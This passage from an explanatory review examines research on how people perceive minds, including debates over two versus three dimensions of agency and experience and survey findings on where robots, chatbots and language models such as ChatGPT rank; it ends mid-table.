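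None of the targets was a robot. The closest were Siri and Google, which came sixth and ninth from the bottom of the 43 targets in the last study. Siri fell between a fertilised egg and a virus, and Google just above bacteria. God also ranked low, two places below a cockroach. On a single scale, that position could mean that the students gave God high marks for morality and none for hunger, or low marks for both. Two dimensions would distinguish these possibilities, for Siri as well as for God.

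### Differences between targets and differences between raters

The rival studies did not all analyse the same differences. Suppose that two raters score a dog and a robot from 0 to 6 on planning, pain and joy:

| Target | Rater | Planning | Pain | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | First | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Dog | Second | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Robot | First | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Robot | Second | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging over the raters gives the dog 2 for planning, 5 for pain and 5 for joy, and the robot 4, 1 and 1. This removes the differences between raters and leaves only the difference between dog and robot. Pain and joy now correlate perfectly with each other and negatively with planning, so an analyst would put pain and joy in one group and planning in another, which is the familiar contrast between experience and agency.

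Subtracting each target's average from its ratings instead removes the difference between the dog and the robot. For both targets, the first rater is now 1 above average for planning and joy, and the second is 1 below. Both are exactly average for pain. Because the raters differ about planning and joy but agree about pain, planning and joy now group together, separately from pain. Both analyses use the same twelve ratings, and neither grouping is a mistake, since the earlier one describes how the targets differ and this one describes how people differ in what they are willing to ascribe.

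Bögemann, Harris and Nestler (2025), in *A question of perspective*, propose that this distinction explains why some studies find two dimensions and others three. They surveyed two online samples, of 157 and 150 people, and looked for factors in each kind of difference. In both samples, the differences between targets yielded two factors in line with agency and experience, and the differences between raters yielded three in line with body, heart and mind. The three rater factors were related to people's demographics, personality and spiritual beliefs, which suggests they reflect lasting differences between people, not just noise.

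This is the best available way to reconcile two dimensions with three, since the same samples produced both structures. It also fits the method of Gray and colleagues, who averaged over raters before their analysis and so kept only differences between targets.

It fits the original three-factor studies less neatly. Weisman and colleagues and Malle analyzed each person's ratings without subtracting each target's average, which mixes differences between targets with differences between raters. In the invented example, planning and joy correlate at −1 between targets and at +1 between raters, and in the four unadjusted rows they correlate at −0.32. One of Weisman and colleagues' loadings shows the effect of this mixing. Doing computations loaded at −0.73 on body, most likely because robots compute and don't get hungry, while beetles get hungry and don't compute. That is a difference between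 two targets, and the loading shrank to −0.40 in the study with 21 targets.

Weisman and colleagues first planned to analyse the beetle and robot ratings separately, which would have isolated the differences between raters. They dropped the plan because it would have missed the main differences between the beetle and the robot. When they ran the separate analyses anyway, the most reliable result was that raters distinguished emotional experience from perceptual experience. This supports the distinction between heart and mind, but it is weaker evidence than finding all three factors would have been.

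Another possible explanation for the disagreement is the task. Weisman and colleagues argued that comparing many targets on one capacity makes people think about targets, while rating one target on many capacities makes them think about capacities. Their evidence was that the 2007 task produced two factors even with their own 40 capacities. But each person in that task judges only one capacity, so researchers have to average across raters, and the analysis changes along with the task. Tzelios and colleagues separated the two by randomly assigning 77 students either to rate a target on every capacity before moving to the next target (Study 2a), or to rate every target on one capacity before moving to the next capacity (Study 2b). After averaging, the first component accounted for 83.3% of the variance in one group and 82.2% in the other. The order of the questions made almost no difference,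 which favours Bögemann and colleagues' account.

The harmed-robot experiments by Wieringa and colleagues are a useful check because the targets hardly differed. Everyone read about the same robot, George, whose caretaker either stabbed a scalpel into its sensors or oiled its circuits. George either could or could not detect and show emotions. The ratings therefore varied mainly between people and, to a lesser degree, between these four versions. If differences between raters always had three dimensions, both experiments should have produced three factors.

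The first experiment, with 429 raters, produced three factors, which the researchers then forced into two. The three were experience, agency, and a factor covering emotion understanding and morality, so they don't match body, heart and mind. The second experiment, with 677 raters, produced two factors without forcing, and these contained the same 13 experience items and five agency items as the forced solution. This gives the two scales some independent support, which they lacked after the first experiment. It also shows that ratings of a single robot can have two dimensions, although the choice of items may partly explain this result. Wieringa and colleagues took their capacities from the 2007 list, which has nothing on seeing or hearing, so few items could form a factor like mind.

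Bögemann and colleagues add that the dimensions on which raters differ depend on the target context. People may disagree about a robot along different dimensions than they do about a dog. If so, three is only the usual number of dimensions for differences between raters.

### Why the distinction leaves one dimension unexplained

Tzelios and colleagues averaged over raters before counting components, as Gray and colleagues did, so both studies analysed differences between targets. Yet Tzelios and colleagues found one dimension, while Gray and colleagues found two. Some other difference between the studies must explain this.

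The second component counted in 2007 largely because the survey had more items, rather than because the targets were so varied. Before rotation, the first component in the 2007 study accounted for 88% of the variance, more than in any of the four studies by Tzelios and colleagues. By this measure, the 2007 ratings were closer to a single dimension than theirs.

The reason is arithmetical. An eigenvalue of 1 is 5.6% of the total variance when there are 18 items and 16.7% when there are six. The second component in 2007 had 8%, enough to pass with 18 items and only half of what it would have needed with six. The broken-stick rule, one of the nine that Tzelios and colleagues applied, is stricter. It imagines breaking a stick at random into as many pieces as there are items, and keeps a second component only if its share of the variance is larger than the expected length of the second-longest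 piece. The following table compares what each rule requires with what the first component left over:

| Study | Items | Needed for an eigenvalue of 1 | Needed under the broken-stick rule | Left over by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | 18 | 5.6% | 13.9% | 11.9% |
| Tzelios and colleagues, Study 1 | 9 | 11.1% | 20.3% | 15.2% |
| Tzelios and colleagues, Studies 2a, 2b and 3 | 6 | 16.7% | 24.2% | 16.7% to 20.3% |

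With a first component this large, no second component could have passed the broken-stick rule in any of these studies, including the one from 2007. In Study 2a, a second component could have reached an eigenvalue of 1 only by explaining nearly all of the remaining variance. Methods that compare the real components with those from shuffled ratings set a similar threshold, since each of the six components from shuffled ratings explains about a sixth of the variance on average. This makes the agreement of nine rules less impressive, because with so few items several of them could hardly have produced any other result.

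These studies were therefore poorly suited to detecting a second dimension of the size that Gray and colleagues reported, though this doesn't show that one exists. Tzelios and colleagues acknowledge that including more capacities might change the structure, and they mention a study in which people rated 36 animals on 40 capacities. It found two factors, emotive traits such as guilt and cognitive traits such as problem-solving, even though the targets included no machines or gods.

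The choice of targets also matters, as the invented table of an adult, a dog, a robot and a rock illustrates. Adding three more humans with the adult's scores and three more objects with the rock's scores raises the first factor's share before rotation from 71% to 90% and lowers the second eigenvalue from 1.14 to 0.39. The dog and the robot keep the same ratings, but they are now two targets among ten instead of two among four. The list that Tzelios and colleagues used has many targets at both extremes, with children, teenagers and adults at one end and a chair, a rock, a virus and a dead person at the other.

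They could reply that most things people encounter have either a full mind or none, and that a list in which God and a robot make up two of 13 targets overrepresents the exceptions. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe how people judge things in general, but it is less helpful for understanding how they judge machines, which are among the exceptions. A dimension that accounts for 8% of the differences between all targets may account for most of the difference between a robot and a dog. It may also matter for moral judgements, as the 2007 results on punishment and harm suggest.

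A wide range of targets doesn't by itself produce one dimension either. The fourth study by Weisman and colleagues found three factors even though its 21 targets included a stapler, a car and seven kinds of non-human mammal. That study used 40 capacities and did not average over raters, so it differs from the work of Tzelios and colleagues in both respects. An experiment in which each person rated all 40 targets on all 40 capacities would be more conclusive. Tzelios and colleagues propose something close to this, spread over several sessions because each person would have to give 1,600 ratings.

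### The same ratings, counted differently

The number of factors a study finds can depend heavily on the rule for deciding how many to keep. For *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, Weisman, King and Humphreys (2025) asked 301 American adults to rate newborns, nine-month-olds and five-year-olds on 60 capacities. Parallel analysis suggested four factors, while a criterion that weighs a model's fit against its complexity suggested eight. The criteria from the 2017 study, which had given three factors for beetles and robots, suggested two.

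The researchers kept four factors: bodily sensation, social connection, cognition and control, and negative affect. Negative affect was much the weakest, accounting for 7% of the total variance, and none of its loadings reached 0.46. They kept it partly because it interests clinicians, since a tendency to negative feelings in infancy is linked to later anxiety and depression. That is a sensible reason to measure negative affect, but it doesn't show whether raters treat it as a distinct part of the mind.

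Even when researchers apply several criteria at once, the number of dimensions they find still depends on the survey. McMurtrie (2023), in *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception*, applied multiple criteria to ratings from 181 people and concluded that there were two dimensions, while Tzelios and colleagues applied nine criteria and concluded that there was one.

### Evidence from other countries

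Most of these raters were Americans recruited online or psychology students, so the number of dimensions might reflect their culture. Weisman later led a study of adults and children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, who answered questions about things such as a rock, a cell phone, a beetle, a child and a ghost. According to UMass Amherst, where one of the researchers works, people in all five places separated thinking and remembering from bodily sensations such as hunger and pain. They differed over whether emotions and social abilities belonged with the body, with the mind or in a third group. Children resembled the adults around them most in how they separated mind from body, and least in where they put emotions.

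Body and mind therefore recur consistently as factors across these five countries, but heart does not. Where heart is not a separate factor, the remaining two are not necessarily agency and experience. Adults in Ghana and Vanuatu grouped emotions with perception and thought, so a feeling such as sadness would belong to the same factor as memory, and pain to the other.

Malle (2021), in *What the mind is*, suspects that the choice of questions caused this merger. None of the study's 23 capacities concerned morality or understanding other people's thoughts and feelings. In American studies that included such capacities, they formed a strong dimension of their own, and emotions moved toward experience. Malle argues that emotion and thought may have looked alike simply because nothing on the list contrasted with both. Repeating the study with the missing items would test this, and the cultural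 difference might shrink.

Results from Fiji suggest a real difference between cultures. In *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* (2019), Willard and McNamara compared 186 American adults and 202 Canadian students with 77 indigenous iTaukei Fijians and 214 Fijians of Indian descent. Both North American samples showed two factors, agency and experience, for human minds and for God's. The Fijian samples showed a third factor, made up of items about social relationships. Both Fijian communities depend heavily on family and social networks, and iTaukei Fijians generally avoid talking about what is in other people's heads, so it would make sense for relationships to matter more in how they describe a mind. However, 77 iTaukei raters are few for a factor analysis.

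The North American half of this study also bears on the proposal by Bögemann and colleagues. When people rated only human minds, or only God's, there were no differences between targets to analyse, but their answers still had two dimensions. Like the second harmed-robot experiment, this result shows that differences between raters need not produce three dimensions.

In *How Does the Mind Grow?* (2026), Xianwei Meng and colleagues asked a different question, which was when children first acquire various capacities. They surveyed adults in Australia, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found two dimensions in every country. Seeing, hunger, fear and pain were among the early capacities, and reasoning, beliefs, self-restraint and pride were among the later ones. These two groups resemble experience and agency, but seeing was grouped with pain, whereas Weisman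 and colleagues found that it went with remembering when people rated beetles and robots. Pride, which was part of experience in 2007, was grouped with self-restraint.

The ages explain the new grouping, since newborns can see and feel pain but cannot reason. A robot with a camera can see but presumably cannot feel pain, so a survey that includes robots gives people a reason to separate seeing from feeling pain. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children’s Minds Grow*, Meng concludes that people have no single fixed view of the mind and that their view depends on the perspective they take.

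## Where robots and other machines fall

Psychologists disagree about the number of dimensions in mind perception, but they mostly agree that people see machines as having moderate agency and little experience. *Robots with Display Screens*, a 2013 experiment by Broadbent and colleagues, summarizes the 2007 survey this way, and *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* still did so in 2026. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* makes the more general claim that people typically grant machines some agency, because machines are built to plan and carry out tasks, but regard them as fundamentally unable to feel.

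Later surveys have also found little perceived experience in machines. The description of their perceived agency as "moderate" is harder to check, because it can mean the middle of the rating scale or the middle of the list of targets. The 2007 survey can't distinguish between these, because all its scores came from comparisons among the same 13 targets.

### Eight devices and a frog

Seven of the 12 other targets in that survey scored below Kismet on agency. They were the three animals and four humans who can do little or nothing for themselves, including the infant and the dead woman. With so many targets of this kind on the list, a robot could rank in the middle even if raters didn't think it capable of much.

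A 2022 survey by Jacobs and colleagues, summarised by Ladak and colleagues, asked people to rate eight real devices from pictures and short descriptions. The devices included the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba, the video telepresence robot Beam, and the humanlike robots Sophia and Atlas. People rated every device between a human fetus and a frog on agency, and below the fetus on experience. Beam scored lowest on agency and Roomba lowest on experience, while Sophia and Atlas scored highest on both.

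In the thesis *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (2025), which reports eleven experiments, Jacobs concludes that people frequently attribute both agency and experience to AI. This is consistent with the frog result, because any rating above zero attributes some agency to a machine, even if a frog is rated higher.

### Fourteen AI systems on a 100-point scale

Ladak and colleagues had people rate each target separately from 0 to 100, which allows a clearer test of "moderate". They aimed for a sample that matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, and kept the 975 people who passed four attention checks. The average ratings covered these ranges:

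| Rating | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Lowest of all targets | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | Rock, 4.01 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | Plate, 3.64 | 96.93 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.20 | Full Self-Driving car, 54.58 | Plate, 9.33 | 94.28 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.41 | Jennie, 35.92 | Rock, 11.74 | 95.39 |

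All 14 AI systems scored below 50 for agency. Jennie, a robotic puppy that provides companionship, was 20% of the way from the rock to the adult human. Cicero, a Meta program that plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and alliances, was 39% of the way. Ladak and colleagues call these scores low to moderate, which is a fairer description than "moderate".

Every AI system scored higher for agency than the plate, the rock, the hard drive and the river, and lower than the ant, the cat, the chimpanzee, the corporation and the adult human. The rating for Cicero, the top AI system, did not differ significantly from a chicken's or a human toddler's, even though it was lower than the ant's.

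ChatGPT came roughly in the middle of the AI systems. Raters gave it significantly less agency than six others, though each difference was small: Cicero, Sophia, Tesla's Full Self-Driving car, the four-legged industrial robot Spot, AlphaZero (a program that plays chess, Go and shogi) and AgentGPT (a program that carries out tasks on its own). They gave it about as much agency as two other chatbots, Replika (a companion) and Wysa (which offers mental health support). Its experience ratings did not differ significantly from those of a rock or a hard drive.

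AI systems varied less in experience ratings than in agency ratings. Jennie had the highest experience rating, followed by Replika and Sophia, and scored at least half a standard deviation above 11 of the other 13 systems. The ant, which had the lowest experience rating of any animal, still scored far above Jennie.

People see smaller differences between the minds of AI systems than between those of AI systems and living things. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a Lund University thesis that used videos to compare robots, chatbots and voice assistants, similarly concluded that users broadly saw such agents' minds as alike, whatever their bodies or behaviour, and as unlike those of humans and other living things.

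### Above a chimpanzee or below an ant

Kismet ranked above a chimpanzee, while later machines, including some that can hold a conversation, ranked below a frog or an ant. Changing opinions of machines may explain part of the difference, but the surveys also used different targets and questions.

The choice of targets determines whether a machine looks moderate. If Ladak and colleagues had included only the AI systems and the four lifeless things, Cicero would have ranked first with the same score of 39.42. If they had included only AI systems, animals and adults, the AI systems would have filled the bottom of the list, with the chicken the only animal near them. A small study by Hwang and Won, which Ladak and colleagues also describe, is an extreme example. Its 36 students rated Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant, "AI" and "a robot", and the only other targets were a computer and themselves.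 The AI systems scored between those two on both dimensions, which is unsurprising given so few comparisons.

This doesn't fully explain why Kismet scored higher than the chimpanzee, since both were on the same list. The 2007 agency factor may help explain it, because it also covered memory, communication and emotion recognition. Raters could have credited a "sociable" robot with those capacities without thinking that it plans better than a chimpanzee. Ladak and colleagues asked only about planning and self-control, so an AI system's memory and fluency didn't count toward its score.

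Even these two items, planning and self-control, measure somewhat different things. Their reliability (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.83, compared with 0.97 for pain and pleasure. If two items vary equally, alpha is 2r / (1 + r), where r is their correlation, so planning and self-control correlated at about 0.71 and pain and pleasure at about 0.94. A machine that raters consider good at planning but incapable of restraint would get a middling average that describes neither judgement.

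Machines could score higher on experience if raters were asked about capacities other than hunger and pain. In *Wall-E vs. Terminator*, Giebeler, Wahn and Wiese (2026) asked 300 people to rate robots from pictures, covering 251 robots in total. They measured experience with the capacities to feel and to sense, and defined sensing as being able to recognise something, especially by seeing, hearing, smelling, tasting or feeling. A robot with a camera arguably meets this definition. Raters still saw more agency than experience in the robots overall, which suggests that the gap does not depend on asking about hunger and pain.

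The form of the question may matter too. In one experiment in Jacobs's thesis, people preferred human-made art over AI-made art more strongly when they had to choose between them than when they rated each on a numerical scale. The 2007 survey used comparisons, while Ladak and colleagues used numerical ratings. The two surveys also differed in their items and descriptions, so no single difference can be identified as the reason a machine ranked above a chimpanzee in the first and below an ant in the second.

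### What two sentences can do

Many raters in the survey by Ladak and colleagues were unfamiliar with several of the AI systems, so they had to rely heavily on a picture and two sentences of description. The descriptions had the same length and structure, but their content differed in ways that could affect agency ratings. For example, raters read that AgentGPT "can achieve complex goals by breaking down instructions into subtasks" and, on the same page, judged how far it can "make plans and work towards goals". Someone who had never heard of AgentGPT could rate it highly simply by believing the description.

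Raters read that Cicero can "use deceptive strategies to compete with the best human players", and AlphaZero's description included "advanced gaming strategies". ChatGPT was described only as answering questions and providing information, and Jennie as responding to touch and sound. These descriptions roughly match the ranking, with the two game-playing programs at the top, ChatGPT in the middle and Jennie last. They may also help explain the ant's high rating, since raters read that ants work together to build nests, transport food and defend their colony.

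The wording of the descriptions can't fully explain the ratings. AgentGPT had the description closest to the survey question but did not get the highest rating. Sophia was among the four highest-rated AI systems even though its description mentioned only simple conversations, public speeches, gestures and facial expressions. Its humanlike body may have made up for the lack of any goals in its description.

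Ladak and colleagues prepared three pictures for each target and showed one at random. The choice of picture made almost no difference to the ratings. But they wrote only one description per target, so we can't separate what people already thought of Cicero from what they had just read about it. Giving half of the raters a plainer description would show how much the wording affects the ratings.

### Blame and moral concern

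The AI systems scored higher on the moral questions than on the questions about mind, and they ranked in a different order. The Full Self-Driving car had the highest moral agency rating of these systems, 54.58, which was not significantly different from a chimpanzee's. Cicero, which ranked first for agency, ranked above only Roomba and AlphaZero for moral agency. ChatGPT's moral agency rating was about the same as a cat's.

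One of the two moral agency items was "How morally wrong would it be for this entity to harm a person?" The other was about how far the entity would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. Ladak and colleagues suggest that raters may have considered how serious the possible harm was, in which case the car's score partly reflects how dangerous cars are. A car can kill someone, while a program that plays Diplomacy mostly harms its opponents' chances of winning. This would also fit the high ratings of Wysa and Replika, since bad advice could hurt a vulnerable user. Raters may also have had Tesla in mind when they assigned responsibility to the car, although a supplementary analysis made this explanation less likely.

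For moral patiency, the top four AI systems were Jennie, Sophia, Spot and the car, all of which have bodies. People can physically hit or damage these machines, which they can't do to ChatGPT. Küster's *I saw it on YouTube* describes the public reaction in 2015 to a video in which Spot's manufacturer, Boston Dynamics, kicked the robot. One viewer felt sorry for it because it looked so much like a dog, and the animal rights group PETA felt obliged to comment. Survey participants showed less sympathy, rating every AI system well below an ant for moral patiency.

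Ladak and colleagues then tested how well perceived mind predicted the moral ratings. In a model of all 26 targets, a rating ten points higher for agency or experience was associated with these differences in the moral ratings:

| Ten points more | Moral agency, AI systems | Moral agency, other targets | Moral patiency, AI systems | Moral patiency, other targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
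| Experience | 1.0 | −0.1 | 5.2 | 4.3 |

Experience mattered more for AI systems than for other targets in both moral ratings. For moral agency, a capacity to feel pain and pleasure made almost no difference to how responsible raters held a human, an animal or a corporation once the model accounted for agency. Perhaps people hesitate to blame something that can't feel guilt or suffer punishment, and they rarely need to ask whether a human can.

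The size of the effect is less certain. When Ladak and colleagues analysed the AI systems alone, ten more points of experience went with 2.6 more points of moral agency, rather than 1.0. In that analysis, agency and experience together explained only 11% of the variance in moral agency and 18% in moral patiency. Each rater also answered all eight questions about a target on one page, so a general liking for the target could have raised several answers at once.

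### Changing how a robot looks

The surveys compare machines that differ in many ways. Jennie is furry, small and made for companionship, and any of these could explain its high experience rating. Experiments can separate these influences by changing only one feature of a robot.

Dolan (2026), in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind*, describes an experiment in which Hietanen, Linnunsalo and Küster used an image generator to make pictures of humanoid robots with and without eyes. Two hundred adults each rated 24 robots from 1 to 9 on items such as acting with self-control and experiencing fear. Eyes raised ratings of both agency and experience, and had a larger effect on robots with childlike proportions than on adult-looking ones. Robots with a screen for a face also scored slightly higher than those with a humanlike face, perhaps because people associate screens with advanced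 technology.

A second experiment timed another 100 people as they sorted pictures and words into categories. People associated eyes with words for agency, such as "planful", and words for experience, such as "sensitive". Tampere University, where the study took place, interprets this as an early, preconscious effect. An automatic association is not the same as a belief. Someone might connect eyes with feeling because most creatures that feel have eyes, and still be sure that this robot feels nothing.

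Across the 251 robots that Giebeler and colleagues studied, more humanlike robots were generally rated higher on both agency and experience, but experience ratings levelled off at medium human-likeness and agency ratings fell sharply among the most humanlike robots. The researchers compare this fall to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel when a robot looks almost but not quite human. Because the study used existing robots that differ in many ways, the results are weaker evidence about causes than the experiment with eyes. They do suggest that a designer who wants a robot to seem capable of planning should not simply make it look as human as possible.

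Earlier experiments have produced different results about which dimension appearance affects. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* (Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which human-looking robots scored higher on experience than mechanical-looking ones. In another, behaviour changed perceived agency, but appearance had no significant effect on it.

### Changing what a robot does

Shimoyama and colleagues tested the effect of behaviour using a small, swaying robot made of gelatin and apple juice, with eyes drawn in edible ink. They showed 1,094 Japanese adults two videos of it. In one, it answered a person's worries calmly in a low male voice. In the other, it babbled like a baby, cheered at a waving hand and a bell, and reacted with fear and then anger to an inflating toy. The researchers modelled the first on God or a strict mentor and the second on an infant. God and the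 infant were the two targets that had differed so much in 2007.

The body was the same in both versions, but the adviser scored about 0.98 higher on agency and the babbling version scored 0.78 higher on experience, on a scale where one unit is roughly a standard deviation. Shimoyama and colleagues also report large effect sizes, 0.80 for agency and 0.72 for experience, on a measure that reaches 1 when everyone who sees a difference sees it in the same direction.

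Some features of the design made large effects likely. Everyone watched both videos, which made the contrast obvious, and the person in the second video named the robot's emotions aloud, with questions such as "Were you surprised?" Viewers may have accepted this description much as readers of a two-sentence text might. The experiment also changed the voice, the language and the story together, so it can't show which mattered most.

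Smaller changes in manner have had less clear effects. Cucciniello, Sangiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *Mind Perception in HRI*, showed people videos of the humanoid robot Pepper giving a man a cognitive test in a friendly, neutral or authoritarian style. The authoritarian robot had red eyes, kept its gaze on the man and told him that time was running out, while the neutral one looked away and gave no feedback. Each viewer saw two of the styles and chose which better reflected each of the 18 capacities from the 2007 survey. The 43 people who compared the authoritarian and neutral robots chose the authoritarian one for an average of 6.30 of the 11 experience items and the neutral one for 4.70. For the seven agency items, the averages were 3.74 and 3.23, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

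Even the difference in experience is doubtful. Cucciniello and colleagues ran 20 tests and therefore required a p-value below 0.002, but the p-value for this difference was 0.003. The difference also depends mainly on two items, personality and consciousness, which 84% and 77% of viewers assigned to the authoritarian robot. These items had loaded almost equally on agency and experience in 2007. Without them, the split would have been nearly even, with viewers assigning an average of 4.70 of the remaining nine items to the authoritarian robot and 4.30 to the neutral one.

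A robot's average experience score can stay the same even when people attribute more of some feelings to it and less of others. Viewers found the friendly Pepper more capable of joy and pleasure than the other versions, and the authoritarian Pepper more capable of fear, pain and rage than the friendly one.

*Android Pretending to Have Similar Traits of Imagination as Humans* tested whether the order of speaking affects how people perceive an android's mind. People and a very humanlike android looked at ten ambiguous pictures together, and each named an animal they saw. People attributed more experience to the android when it answered first. Its answer may then have seemed like its own impression instead of a reaction to theirs. The order had no effect on perceived agency, possibly because the android's appearance had already pushed agency ratings close to their maximum.

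Researchers have also reported opposite effects of reliability. Abubshait and Wiese (2017), in *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine*, cite studies in which reliable behaviour led people to see a mind in a robot. Cucciniello and colleagues cite other studies that link unpredictability and poor performance to more perceived intentionality. Both could be true if people look for intentions when a robot responds to them consistently and when it does something they can't explain. In the second case, a failure could make a machine seem more like an agent.

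### Changing what a robot is for

A robot's role appears to affect how much experience people attribute to it more than how much agency. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites a finding that people attribute more emotional capacities, but not more cognitive capacities, to social robots than to economic ones. Shimoyama and colleagues describe the two kinds as robots that provide companionship and robots that work in a store. People were also less willing to harm the robots with social value.

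Jennie and Spot fit this pattern on experience. Jennie, the companion, scored at least half a standard deviation higher than Spot, the industrial robot. But Spot scored higher on agency by a similar margin. Their roles may not explain that difference, because Spot was also described as navigating and carrying out inspections autonomously.

A robot's social manner does not always change how people see its mind. Cucciniello and colleagues cite a study in which a humanoid robot had either an emotional, sociable personality or a competitive one focused on winning a game. Ratings of the robot's mind did not differ significantly between the two.

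People may also respond differently when they meet a robot in person. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments to test whether how researchers introduce a robot and how it behaves influence mind perception. Both did in virtual environments but not in real-world ones. Most of the evidence on eyes, voices and manners comes from pictures and videos, so these effects could be considerably smaller in person.

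## Where language models fall

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that have learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. They have no eyes, face or body, so they lack most of the features that raise or lower ratings of robots, and people have to judge them mainly by what they write. Researchers have interpreted these judgements to mean both that people see language models as thinking without feeling and that most people already grant them some experience, two interpretations that seem to conflict.

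In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for experience level with a rock's, which supports the first reading. But the survey included only four questions about each system's mind, and a longer list of capacities gives a more detailed picture.

### High marks for thinking, low marks for feeling

For *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 470 American adults in November 2024 to rate language models in general on 40 capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). They took 34 items from the list by Weisman and colleagues and six, such as knowing things and having intelligence, from an earlier study of ChatGPT. They wanted the views of laypeople, so they excluded anyone who worked in computing or claimed more than basic knowledge of AI. Most raters had little experience with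 these systems: 13% had heard of ChatGPT but never used it, 47% had used it only a few times, and 8% used it more than twice a week. The raters were also unusually well educated, with 441 of the 470 holding at least a bachelor's degree.

In a fuller analysis of the same ratings, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, extracted three factors, which they called cognitive, emotional and physiological. The last column of this table converts each average into a position between the bottom and the top of the scale:

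| Factor | Average rating (1 to 7) | Distance from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 4.60 | 60% |
| Emotional | 1.75 | 13% |
| Physiological | 1.12 | 2% |

Everyone in this study rated the same target, so the factors describe how people differ in what they ascribe to language models. The three factors accounted for 26%, 15% and 4.84% of the variance. Weisman and colleagues' 5% minimum would have excluded the third, leaving two. Its small share makes sense if it is the physiological factor, because people can't differ much about a capacity that nearly all of them deny.

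Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found a similar gap in a study of 529 people, using two factors named Thinking and Experience. ChatGPT scored higher on Thinking than infants, animals and robots, but lower than adults. On Experience, it scored below everything except robots.

Ladak and colleagues found that people gave every AI system less agency than a cat or an ant, so it is surprising that a language model scored above the animals for thinking. Much of the difference probably comes from which capacities each study used to measure agency. Ladak and colleagues asked about planning and self-control, while the cognitive items in the 40-item survey include knowing, remembering and doing computations, which a chatbot displays in almost every conversation. Among people who saw no video before answering, remembering things was the highest-rated of the capacities that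 Weisman and colleagues had classed as mind.

### Goals, choices and intentions

The conference paper of 2025 sorted the 40 items differently from the paper of 2026. It used the body, heart and mind groups that Weisman and colleagues had found for 21 other targets, and this scattered the capacities related to goals across all three:

| Capacity items | Group | Average rating of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
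| Working toward a goal, making choices, considering choices | Mind | 4.68 |
| Exercising self-restraint, telling right from wrong | Heart | 2.63 |
| Having intentions, having free will | Body | 1.66 |

Among raters who saw no video, having intentions was the highest-rated of the 15 body items, and getting hungry was the lowest. Working toward a goal ranked sixth among the 13 mind items, and making choices ranked eighth.

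When Chen and colleagues grouped the capacities using ratings of language models, having intentions, free will and thoughts moved from the body group to the emotional factor. Holding beliefs and being self-aware moved there from the heart group. Weisman and colleagues suspected that people rating beetles took free will to mean moving without an outside push. Raters could hardly have read it that way for language models, which don't move.

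People seem to accept that a language model can work toward a goal while largely denying that it intends anything. These views are consistent, because someone who asks ChatGPT to plan a holiday supplies the goal and can see the answer making progress toward it without thinking that ChatGPT wants anyone to go on holiday. But a survey will therefore produce a much higher agency score if its questions are about working toward goals than if they are about intentions.

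The grouping also affects how much feeling people appear to ascribe. The same people's ratings averaged 2.63 for the heart group but 1.75 for the emotional factor, partly because the heart group included doing computations and reasoning about things, which people readily grant to a language model.

### What a short video changed

Three quarters of these raters had first watched one of three videos, each less than five minutes long, and the rest had watched nothing. Chen and colleagues based the videos on the stances that Dennett described. The physical stance video presented language models as machines that predict the next word. The design stance video presented them as tools and gave advice on how to phrase requests. The intentional stance video presented them as companions. Its narrator said that talking to one is "like talking to a close friend who truly cares about you", and called language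 models "social and intelligent beings".

Only the companion video changed the ratings of mental capacities:

| Factor | Companion video | All other raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 | 0.53 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.02 |

The cognitive and emotional ratings rose by the same number of points, but the emotional ratings started much closer to the bottom, so their distance from the lowest possible score nearly doubled, from 0.62 to 1.15. Even so, people who had just heard that a language model truly cares about them rated its emotional capacities less than a fifth of the way up the scale.

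The machine and tool videos made no reliable difference to the ratings. With the body, heart and mind groups weighted equally, the average was 2.80 after the machine video, 2.90 after the tool video and 2.89 for people who saw no video. Learning that a language model predicts words did not persuade people that it thinks less. Perhaps they already thought of it as a machine, or saw no conflict between having a mechanism and being able to reason.

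Part of the companion effect comes from people repeating what the video said. The researchers identified five capacities that the companion video mentioned, such as having a personality. The companion group's ratings were 0.99 higher than those of the group without a video on these five, and 0.39 higher on the other 35. The smaller figure is better evidence of a general change in how people saw language models, but it may still overstate that change. The narrator spoke of AI companions having their own preferences, which is close to having desires, one of the other 35 capacities. The researchers also told people to answer from both their prior experience and what they had just learned in the video, so some may simply have been doing as they were told.

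Stone also tried to change people's views with news stories that described language models using either humanlike or computational metaphors, and found no effect. This may be compatible with the video experiment, because a metaphor in a news story is a much weaker intervention than a narrator who says that a program cares about the viewer. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* cites other work in which media portrayals did shape how people saw the minds of machines. These results suggest that explicit claims about companionship can raise ratings, while a journalist's choice between "thinks" and "computes" may matter less than critics of humanlike language fear.

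### Nine months later

Chen and colleagues repeated the video experiment in August 2025 with 604 new raters and ten of the 40 capacities. The five cognitive items were reasoning, doing computations, knowing things, remembering and having intelligence. The five emotional items were the ones on free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness. The averages for these ten items were:

| Items | November 2024 | August 2025 |
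|---|---|---|
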